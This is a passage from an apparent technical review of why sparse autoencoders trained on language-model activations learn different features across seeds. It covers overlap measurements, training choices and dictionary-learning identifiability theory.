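Depth had a clearer effect in two of the models. In GPT-2, with 16,384 features, the unstable share was 22% at layer 4, 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B it fell from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. In Pythia-160M it fell steadily with depth only in the dictionaries of 32,768 features, from 11% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 10.

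*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* confirms the effect of $k$ on a smaller model, Pythia-70M, with three seeds and 8,192 features. After a billion training tokens, 64% of features matched in all three runs at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3.4% at $k = 256$. Much of the drop at $k = 256$ was due to dead or nearly dead features, since only 21% of the dictionary was active often enough to count as live. But even among the live features, only about 16% matched in all three runs.

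The same paper checked whether these matches were real by comparing when the features were active. At $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, the coefficients of a stable feature had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of its best match in another run, and at most 0.03 with those of its second-best match. Most of these features therefore had one clear counterpart that was active on nearly the same tokens.

Paulo and Belrose argued that feature absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement, because a smaller $k$ and longer training both make absorption worse but increase the overlap. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the available test was designed mostly for the residual stream and may miss absorption in MLPs.

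### ReLU, TopK and the cost of agreement

Earlier studies found high overlap between runs. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 and found that two seeds gave similar features, judged by each feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature in the other run. According to Paulo and Belrose, previous work had found that more than 90% of features were shared between seeds on GPT-2.

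Paulo and Belrose attribute the higher overlap figures to smaller dictionaries and to the use of ReLU instead of TopK. Dictionary size is probably not the whole explanation, because the dictionaries of Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 features. In the SAE they examined most closely, about 26,000 of these were still alive after training. When Paulo and Belrose compared types of SAE on GPT-2, those trained with an L1 penalty did overlap more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

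Gerasimov and colleagues measured this overlap at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in every SAE. Two of the SAE types they compared are variants of TopK. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs instead of the number for each input. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct inputs well at several sparsity levels.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
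|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
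| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, but at about the same sparsity they explained less variance than TopK SAEs (0.833 against 0.892). Among TopK SAEs, a larger $k$ improved reconstruction but made features less stable. TopK and BatchTopK gave nearly identical results, so it seems to make no difference whether the limit on active features applies to each input or to the batch average.

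The trade-off between stability and reconstruction varies with the type of autoencoder. ReLU needed nearly three times as many active features per input as TopK (91 compared with 32) to explain almost the same variance, but more of its features were stable (76% compared with 62%). JumpReLU did better. With 93 active features, it explained as much variance as TopK with 80, and the share of its features that were unstable was a third as large.

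The training objective also affects how much the features overlap. Braun and colleagues trained some SAEs "end to end", which meant the SAEs had to preserve the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation, but did not have to reproduce the activation itself. Their features differed considerably from seed to seed, although the SAEs used the same ReLU function and L1 penalty. When Braun and colleagues also required the SAEs to reproduce the activations in later layers, the features became similar across seeds again. Many different dictionaries can evidently preserve a model's predictions, and requiring them to match activations narrows the choice.

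### More training data

Longer training reduces the disagreement between runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* compares three runs on Pythia-70M at $k = 64$. Among features that matched in both of the other runs or in neither, the share that matched in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

Gerasimov and colleagues extended training on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, dropping only about two percentage points between one billion and ten billion tokens. The stable share was still rising at the end, but more and more slowly.

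In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose. On Gemma 2 2B, the share of features in common with the reference was 2.2%, 16.9% and 28.9% for BatchTopK SAEs, and 28.4%, 41.1% and 47.3% for ReLU SAEs. ReLU SAEs also had the higher share on the other two models, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B.

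Reconstruction became good long before the features settled, so a researcher who stopped training when the reconstruction looked good would have a dictionary that was still changing. One measure of reconstruction quality is how much of the language model's predictive ability survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation, where replacing the activation with zeros counts as 0%. On Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK SAEs scored between 98.4% and 98.7% after 5 million tokens, and about 99% after 500 million. But only 1.1% of the features matched those of the reference after 5 million tokens, and only 18.2% after 50 million.

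Many of the missing features had a rough counterpart in the reference. In the Qwen3-8B comparison at 50 million tokens, the share of matching features rose from 18% at a cosine cut-off of 0.7 to 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3. For Gemma 2 2B at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave 67% of features the same partner, although the average decoder cosine was only 0.45.

These figures measure the effect of data, so they can't be used as estimates of the overlap between seeds. Ghosh and colleagues give index numbers for three matched pairs of features, and in two of the pairs both features have the same index. That would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights, so they probably shared a seed, which may have increased the agreement.

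Two runs with the same seed can still learn different features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* includes a pair of SAEs that start from identical weights but receive the data in different orders. Their overlap fell during training, to 30% at the 0.9 cut-off, compared with 20% for different seeds. Overlap rates from runs with a fixed data order leave out the disagreement that data order can cause.

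### What unstable features respond to

Unstable features are active less often than stable ones. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, an unstable feature was active on 0.18% of tokens on average and a stable one on 0.44%. About 1,600 of the 16,384 features were unstable, and together they supplied about three of the 64 active features on a typical token, while stable features supplied about 38.

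Paulo and Belrose found a similar but less regular pattern. The most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine runs, and the rarest in only one. Yet a significant number of orphans were active more often than features found in all nine, so frequency alone does not determine whether a feature reappears in other runs.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different kinds of text. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of each feature from examples of the text that activated it. Unstable features mostly responded to the surface form of words, such as "Tro" or "wr" at the start. Stable features more often responded to a phrase or a grammatical role, such as "no longer" or reflexive pronouns. Among features with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" occurred in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for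 stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4% and 32%.

The difference is large enough to predict stability from the explanations alone. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 a hundred labelled explanations, without telling it what the labels meant, and asked it to label a hundred more. Its labels were correct 88% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Some stable features respond to a single word or a fragment, so the division between surface form and meaning is only a tendency.

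### Masking stable and unstable features

To find out how much the two groups matter, Gerasimov and colleagues masked features in a trained SAE and measured the damage. Masking sets the coefficients of the chosen features to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Masking equal numbers of stable and unstable features would be an unfair comparison, because unstable features are active less often and removing a seldom-active feature does little damage on average. The experiment therefore masked $4N$ unstable features for every $N$ stable ones, with both sets chosen at random ten times. A factor of about 2.4 would have been enough to offset the difference in frequency. Masking 400 stable features removes about 1.8 active features per token, whereas masking 1,600 unstable ones removes about 2.9, so in this respect the test favoured finding a larger effect for unstable features.

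Masking also tends to shorten the reconstruction, which could do damage of its own. They therefore repeated the measurements after rescaling each masked reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(-M)}$ to the length of the full reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{a}} = \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(-M)} \cdot \frac{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{(-M)} \rVert_2}.$$

Here $M$ is the set of masked features. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

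Two scores measured the damage from masking features. The first was the fall in explained variance. The second was how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next token when the masked reconstruction replaced the original activation and the remaining layers ran as usual. Masking unstable features changed both scores only slightly, even with four times as many features removed. Masking far fewer stable features did much more harm.

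The correction roughly equalises how often features are active, but not how strongly. Stable features are more likely to have large coefficients, which probably explains some of the difference. Both scores are also averages over all tokens, so a feature that matters a great deal on only a few inputs would barely affect them. This is a minor limitation for faithfully summarising what a layer usually does. It is more serious for anyone hoping to prove that a model never lies, because such a proof depends on rare cases.

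### Interpretable orphans and untrained networks

Paulo and Belrose tested whether orphans are meaningless and could be discarded. They had a language model write an explanation for every feature in two of their SAEs, then scored each explanation by how well it predicted which of 200 passages activated the feature. The average score was 0.72. Features found in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of the features found in only one run also had high scores. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the two features had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

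Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single run misses some interpretable features. That seems right if "interpretable" means that a short description predicts when the feature is active. It is harder to establish that the language model uses such a feature, because features of an untrained network can also score well on this measure.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained models and on several versions with random weights. In some versions, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. Another version was the model before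 any training. As a control, they kept the trained weights but replaced a token's embedding with new random noise each time the token appeared.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations by asking a language model whether the tokens marked in a passage had activated the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The difference was larger in small models, which fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

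In the randomised models, most features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens, whereas in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range. A feature that is active on a single word is easy to describe accurately, so it can get a high score even if no learned computation produces it. Heap and colleagues suggest that random weights may preserve the sparse structure of language, but they leave the cause open.

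Whether features reappear across seeds distinguishes trained from untrained networks more sharply than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied the same SAE procedure to GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed and most features were unstable, yet many explanations still scored well. The large stable share in the trained model must therefore depend on what GPT-2 learned.

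The control compares whole dictionaries, so it cannot show whether a particular unstable feature in a trained model is an artefact. The Supreme Court feature could be a real distinction that the other run divided differently, or a pattern in the text that the language model never uses. Its explanation score of 0.865 is compatible with both.

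## When data determine a dictionary, and when they do not

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it except for the order and scale of its features, which don't affect what an SAE can reconstruct. If a layer's dictionary were identifiable and training always found it, independent runs would agree on every feature. They don't, so at least one of these conditions fails.

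Signal-processing researchers studied this problem, which they called dictionary learning, well before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Their theorems treat three questions separately, whereas a comparison of two SAEs mixes them together. The first is whether a given dictionary allows only one sparse code (list of coefficients) for each activation. The second is whether a set of activations allows only one dictionary. The third is whether training finds that dictionary.

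### Unique codes and the spark

The classical condition for unique codes comes from Donoho and Elad (2003), *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its features that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with all weights nonzero, equals zero. If two different codes, each with at most $k$ active features, produce the same activation, subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most $2k$ features that equals zero. This is impossible if the spark is greater than $2k$, so each activation then has at most one code with $k$ or fewer active features.

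The three features of the earlier worked example, $\mathbf{f}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{f}_2 = (0, 1)$ and $\mathbf{f}_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, are linearly dependent, since $\mathbf{f}_3 = 0.6\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 0.8\,\mathbf{f}_2$. No two of them are parallel, so the spark is 3, and the condition $2k < 3$ guarantees a unique code only when one feature is active. With two active features, the activation $(1.3, 1.5)$ equals both $1.3\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 1.5\,\mathbf{f}_2$ and $0.175\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 1.875\,\mathbf{f}_3$. Requiring non-negative coefficients rules out a third code, which uses $\mathbf{f}_2$ and $\mathbf{f}_3$, but leaves these two.

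The spark is a worst-case measure. A single trio like this among 16,384 features lowers the spark of the whole dictionary to 3, however well separated the other features are. More generally, if more than $r$ features lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace, the spark is at most $r + 1$. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with ground-truth features crowded into such a subspace, and their SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

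Calculating the spark of a large dictionary is impractical because it requires checking a vast number of subsets. An easier test to compute uses $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two features. Any $s$ features of length 1 are linearly independent if $(s-1)\mu < 1$, so codes with $k$ active features are unique if $(2k-1)\mu < 1$. For $k = 64$, this test requires $\mu$ to be below 0.008. But by the Welch bound, any set of 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions has at least one pair with an absolute cosine of 0.035 or more. For a dictionary of that size, the test can therefore show uniqueness only for codes with at most 14 active features.

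A dictionary can fail the test and still have unique codes. Randomly drawn directions in 768 dimensions almost surely have a spark of 769, the maximum, which guarantees unique codes with up to 384 active features. But the guarantee only covers codes that reconstruct the activation exactly. When features are *nearly* dependent, very different codes can produce nearly the same activation, and a small reconstruction error is enough to make them indistinguishable.

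### Unique dictionaries

When the dictionary is unknown, the theorems require the data to be varied as well as sparse. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) proved an early result of this kind in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of $k$ features from a dictionary whose spark exceeds $2k$, and that every possible set of $k$ features occurs in at least $k + 1$ activations. The activations must also be in general position, so that $k + 1$ of them fall in a common $k$-dimensional subspace only if they use the same features.

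The rival dictionary and its codes must also meet these conditions. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) objects that requiring general position, though mild in practice, basically assumes uniqueness from the start. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed all restrictions on the rival except those on its size and on the number of features it uses per activation, which is at most $k$.

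The proof is short when $k = 1$. Suppose the data contain each true feature on its own. Each true feature must then be a multiple of one feature in any rival dictionary of the same size. Two true features cannot be multiples of the same rival feature, because they would be parallel and the spark would be 2. Each rival feature therefore corresponds to exactly one true feature, and the dictionaries differ only in order and scale.

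For larger $k$, the argument uses subspaces. Activations built from features 1 and 2 span one plane, and those built from features 1 and 3 span another. Given enough activations in each plane, a rival dictionary that uses two features at a time must have a pair spanning each plane. The planes intersect in a single line along feature 1, so the rival dictionary must contain that direction too. This step requires feature 1 to occur with more than one other feature. If it always occurred with feature 2, the data would determine their plane but not the two directions within it.

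Hillar and Sommer show that $k+1$ random activations for each set of $k$ features are enough to determine the dictionary, with probability one. The dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 have 16,384 features and $k = 64$, which gives more than $10^{180}$ such sets, while the training data had a billion tokens. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer say that experiments succeed with less data. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) reduced the number of distinct sets that must occur in the data from combinatorial to polynomial. They also showed that some or all of the true features can be recovered from noisy data even if the spark condition fails or the assumed dictionary is too large.

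Under these conditions, any algorithm that reconstructs the data sparsely enough has found the true dictionary, whatever its starting weights. But Hillar and Sommer leave open whether an algorithm will find such a reconstruction. Dictionary learning is usually a non-convex problem, so training can stop at a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves. *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (2012) proves that, with high probability, there is a local minimum near the true dictionary if its features are sufficiently distinct. Training can therefore stop near the true dictionary, but other local minima may exist far from it.

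### A constructed example with a parent and a child

Two dictionaries can fit the same data equally well. For example, let $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ be perpendicular unit vectors that represent ground-truth features. The feature $\mathbf{p}$ is a parent, such as "starts with S", and $\mathbf{c}$ is a child, such as "the word *short*", which occurs only when its parent does. The data consist of two activations, $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. One dictionary is $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{c}\}$, and the other is $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{q}\}$, where $\mathbf{q} = (\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$.

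| Activation | Coefficients of $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ | L1 cost | Coefficients of $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ | L1 cost |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| $\mathbf{p}$ | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly with at most two active features. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ can therefore reach zero loss with either, and its starting weights can determine which it learns. The encoder can compute the coefficients for either dictionary. For $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{c}\}$, its rows can equal the features. For $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{q}\}$, the rows $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}$ and $\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{c}$, with zero biases, give exactly the coefficients in the table.

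Among two-feature dictionaries that reconstruct both activations perfectly, $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{q}\}$ always has the lowest L1 penalty. When features have length 1 and coefficients are non-negative, the coefficients must sum to at least the length of the vector they produce. The two activations have lengths 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, and only $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{q}\}$ reaches both minimums. This dictionary shows feature absorption, because $\mathbf{p}$ is inactive on $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ although the parent is present. TopK with $k = 1$ leads to the same dictionary, since no other can reconstruct both activations with one feature each.

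Runs can thus agree perfectly on a dictionary that differs from the ground truth. The example is consistent with two of the findings on overlap: SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK SAEs, and a smaller $k$ increases both agreement and absorption. But the example has only two activations in a plane, which is too simple to show that this mechanism explains either finding in a language model.

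If two runs learned these two dictionaries, the usual matching rules, even that of Paulo and Belrose, would count both features as shared. The cosine similarity of $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ is 0.71, just above the cut-off of 0.7. With the encoder rows given above, the encoder cosines are 0.71 and 1.

The two dictionaries belong to a continuous family. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses an identity which, for an activation with parent strength $s$ and child strength $t$, reads

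$$s\,\mathbf{p} + t\,\mathbf{c} = (s + \lambda t)\,\mathbf{p} + t\,(\mathbf{c} - \lambda \mathbf{p}).$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the true pair, and $\lambda = -1$ gives $\mathbf{p}$ and a multiple of $\mathbf{q}$. Every $\lambda \geq -1$ reconstructs the example's two activations perfectly with non-negative coefficients. With the features scaled to length 1, the L1 cost on $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ is $1 + \lambda + \sqrt{1 + \lambda^2}$, which over this range is lowest at $\lambda = -1$.

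More varied data can reverse the outcome. If the child is sometimes far stronger than its parent, a negative $\lambda$ would make the coefficient of $\mathbf{p}$ negative on those inputs, and SAE coefficients cannot be negative. This leaves $\lambda \geq 0$, where the L1 penalty is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, the true pair. TopK still does not distinguish between these values, but for all of them each of the two features is active on the same inputs as before. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* accordingly proves, for parents and children, that a good enough dictionary recovers *when* each feature is active, but does not claim that it recovers the feature's direction.

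### Real activations against the assumptions

The classical theorems assume that every activation is an exact sum of a few features, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, 64 active features explained only 89% of the variance. Garfinkle and Hillar's result allows for error in the data, but the uncertainty about the dictionary grows with that error. The unexplained 11% may also contain structure, such as missing features, which SAEs with different seeds can fit in different ways.

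Nobody knows the true number of features $M$ or the number $K$ that are active at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves a form of uniqueness that lets both vary. It assumes that every combination of $K$ features occurs with enough variety in the coefficients. It also requires a number $\gamma > 0$ such that

$$\lVert \mathbf{B}\mathbf{v} \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_2$$

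for every vector $\mathbf{v}$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries, where the columns of $\mathbf{B}$ are the features and $k$ is the number of them that a code may use. This strengthens the spark condition, because sets of $2k$ features must be independent by a margin. Under these assumptions, no dictionary that describes every activation exactly can use fewer than $K$ features at a time, and one with fewer than $M$ features must sometimes use at least $2K$.

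The margin excludes the infinitely large dictionary that Gao and colleagues described, which has a separate feature for every activation. Many of its features would be almost identical, so the difference between two of them would be too short to satisfy the margin. SAE training imposes no such margin. The theorem also cannot cover dictionaries that have more than $M$ features and use $K$ or more at a time, because such a dictionary could consist of all the true features and some arbitrary extra ones. An SAE that is larger than the true dictionary has room for features that the data do not determine.

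A dictionary that is too small can still contain some of the true features. The same paper's "recovery principle" assumes that the SAE uses the right $K$, comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss, and sees no pair of features that always occur together. A dictionary of $m$ features then recovers ground-truth feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the feature occurs, $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all features rarer than the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. If the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the guarantee covers a number of features that grows like $\sqrt{m}$. Simulations in the paper recovered far more. The principle suggests why rare features were the likeliest to appear in only one run: the guarantee runs out before it reaches them.

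The paper tested the idea on SAEs for two text-embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors. For one model, 72.6% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a counterpart in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. For the other model, 69.4% did. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, whereas principal components shared at most 15%. These results are consistent with a set of ground-truth features that larger dictionaries recover step by step. But the test is lenient, because the theory leaves $C$ unknown and so doesn't predict how many features should match.

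A wrong value of $k$ can also cause errors. In one of these models, the feature for words starting with "a" became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier again in the largest dictionaries. This pattern disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had the same $k$ as the largest, 128 instead of 32 or 64. Part of what looks like feature splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active features.

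### Features that occur together

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, quantify how often features may occur together. They call a dictionary identifiable if every other dictionary that explains the data either matches it, up to order, scale and a small error, or splits each of its features into several that add up to the original direction. The number of features and their distribution need not be known in advance.

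They prove that an identifiable dictionary exists under four conditions. The number of active features must stay below a fixed constant, active features' coefficients must not be too small on average, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. Finally, $\rho_2$, the largest share of one feature's occurrences in which some other feature is also present, must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of ground-truth features. Here too, rival dictionaries must satisfy the same conditions, so the theorem does not rule out a dictionary with strongly overlapping features.

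Chen and colleagues tested the threshold with 256 artificial features in 48 dimensions, where $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 6%. The share of features that an SAE recovered dropped sharply as $\rho_2$ approached that level. For 16,384 features, the threshold would be about 0.8%. Language features easily break this condition, since a child feature always occurs with its parent. The condition is sufficient for uniqueness, so the dictionary may still be unique when the condition fails.

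### Proofs that training recovers features

Chen and colleagues also prove that a training method can find the ground-truth features. Their method, bias adaptation, controls sparsity by adjusting each feature's encoder bias until the feature is active on a chosen share of inputs. For the proof, they fix the biases, replace ReLU with a smooth function, draw the ground-truth features from a normal distribution and assume that these features all occur about equally often. The SAE then has, with high probability, at least one feature closely aligned with each ground-truth feature after a limited number of training steps.

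The proof also scales the SAE's output down almost to zero, so that each feature learns as if the others were absent. This greatly increases the number of features the theorem requires, to roughly $n\,(1/p)^{1/h^2}$, where $p$ is the share of inputs on which each SAE feature is active and $h$ measures how large a ground-truth feature's coefficients are. With $n = 384$, $p = 0.01$ and three equally strong features per input, $h^2$ is $1/3$ and this comes to 384 million features.

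In simulations with normal output, an SAE with at most three times as many features as the ground truth was enough. Once one SAE feature has learned a direction, that direction disappears from the residual and no longer attracts other features. The theorem does not account for this interaction. It also does not cover the surplus SAE features, so two runs could both recover the entire ground truth and still differ in most of their features.

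*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes much sparser data. It proves that as the probability of any given feature being absent approaches 1, the best SAE is unique and fully recovers the ground-truth features. In that limit, almost every input with any active features has only one, as in the $k = 1$ case of the classical theory, where parent and child features cannot occur together.

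### An encoder too weak for the code

An SAE can have the correct dictionary while its encoder assigns the wrong coefficients. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore treat an SAE as identifiable only if independent runs agree on both the dictionary and the coefficients. They prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different features on the same inputs.

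Their positive theorem replaces the spark with a condition on the combinations of features that occur in practice. The features active on two randomly chosen inputs must together be close to perpendicular, meaning that a weighted sum of them has nearly the same length as the vector of weights. The codes must also be varied, and reconstruction error must be low on practically every input. Two SAEs that meet these conditions have nearly the same dictionary and codes, and the differences vanish as the error approaches zero.

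Nelson and colleagues generated artificial activations in 768 dimensions from 4,096 random features and trained pairs of SAEs on them. They replaced TopK with AbsTopK, which keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. After matching, the average absolute decoder cosine was 0.94, but for a typical input, the overlap between the two sets of active features (intersection over union) was only 0.49. When they computed the codes from the same dictionaries with a slower search algorithm, the overlap rose to 0.91, so the dictionaries were good enough and the one-layer encoder was the weak point.

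An encoder that refines its answer over five steps almost closed the gap, with an average cosine of 0.999 and an overlap of 0.997. An ordinary TopK SAE reached only 0.61 and 0.11, but the comparison was unfair because the artificial coefficients could be negative. TopK therefore needed two opposite features for every true one, and it had room for only half the features it needed.

On activations from Pythia-160M, the same refinement did not make separate runs converge on the same features. The table compares ordinary TopK, AbsTopK and the five-step encoder, which also used AbsTopK, along with a penalty that favours nearly perpendicular features.

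| SAE on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Average decoder cosine | Overlap of active features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The five-step encoder had the lowest error and the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle, since the encoder is powerful enough to reconstruct well. That is plausible, but an error of 0.148 is also far from the limit in which their theorem makes the differences vanish. Several dictionaries might fit the activations about equally well, in which case better optimisation alone would not make the runs agree.

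## Why training settles on different features

Runs with different starting weights can learn different features because training stops short of the best dictionary, because several dictionaries fit the activations equally well, or for both reasons. Researchers have proposed several more specific causes, and some have changed the training procedure in ways that help test them.

### Local minima

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the non-convex SAE loss, which has many local minima where training can stop. With a convex loss, the average of two best solutions is also a best solution. This does not hold for SAEs, because reordering the features leaves the loss unchanged, while averaging the weights of two orderings blends unrelated features. But matching already ignores the order of features, so this kind of non-convexity cannot produce orphans. Non-convexity allows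 runs to find different features, but it is not enough to predict how many will differ, or which ones. Paulo and Belrose remark that one might have expected different local minima to share more features.

Artificial data built from known features give more direct evidence. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) built 80-dimensional activations from 100 random ground-truth features, combining five at a time, with some features much more common than others. Unique codes require a spark above 10, and random directions in 80 dimensions almost surely have a spark of 81, so enough data of this kind determine the dictionary. They compared ordinary TopK SAEs with "ordered" SAEs, which have the same form but a loss that also trains the features at the start of the list to reconstruct the activations as well as they can without the later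 ones.

| SAE | Average cosine between seeds | Average cosine with ground truth | Reconstruction error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.0257 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.0073 |

The ordinary SAEs could have learned a better dictionary but did not, so local minima probably caused at least some of the differences between them. They were also more similar to each other than to the ground truth, so separate runs must have made some of the same errors.

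The more constrained SAE reconstructed better, which surprised Wang and colleagues. In another artificial test, with 32 features in 16 dimensions, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as ordinary ones but reconstructed worse. The harm from local minima therefore seems to depend on the data and the training set-up.

### The freedom that a fixed k leaves

In the earlier example of a parent and a child feature, two dictionaries had the same TopK loss, and an L1 penalty favored one of them. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that the hard limit on active features, whether it applies to each input or to a whole batch, is the main source of seed dependence in TopK SAEs. SAEs with an L1 penalty instead of that limit had almost no unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues explain the effect of $k$ in the same way, saying that a larger $k$ gives an SAE more ways to build the same activation.

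The most extreme case is in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, where only 3.4% of features matched in all three runs at $k = 256$. The activations had 512 dimensions, so a dictionary's spark could be at most 513. Unique codes require a spark greater than $2k$, so they are possible only up to $k = 256$.

The cut-off of 0.7 does not explain the low match rate at $k = 256$. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* also tried a separate cut-off for each $k$, set at the 95th percentile of similarities from random comparisons. With these cut-offs, at most 15% of features matched at $k = 256$, compared with at least 66% at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$. But the many dead features at $k = 256$ suggest that training also went badly in other ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of the freedom that a large $k$ allows.

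### Concepts that fill several dimensions

Superposition, as described so far, gives each ground-truth feature a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures. At layer 19, the activations for each concept lay along a smooth, often curved shape, with similar meanings close together. The days of the week, for example, formed a cycle. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the model's output smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes. The paper calls them manifolds, a mathematical term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

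An SAE can represent a circle of activations in infinitely many ways. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around the circle, and an SAE with $k = 2$ has three features in the same plane, 120 degrees apart. Every activation lies on or between two neighbouring features, so a non-negative combination of those two reconstructs it exactly. This remains true if all three features rotate by the same angle. The data do not determine the angle, so it can depend on the starting weights. An L1 penalty does not determine it either, because the average penalty over an evenly filled circle is the same for every angle. The penalty could favour some angles over others if the activations were uneven, for instance if they formed seven clusters, one for each day of the week.

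Bhalla and colleagues distinguish several ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. In "capture", a small fixed group of features spans the space that contains the manifold, as the three features do here. In "shattering", different features cover different stretches of the manifold, with little overlap. In "dilution", many partly redundant features overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

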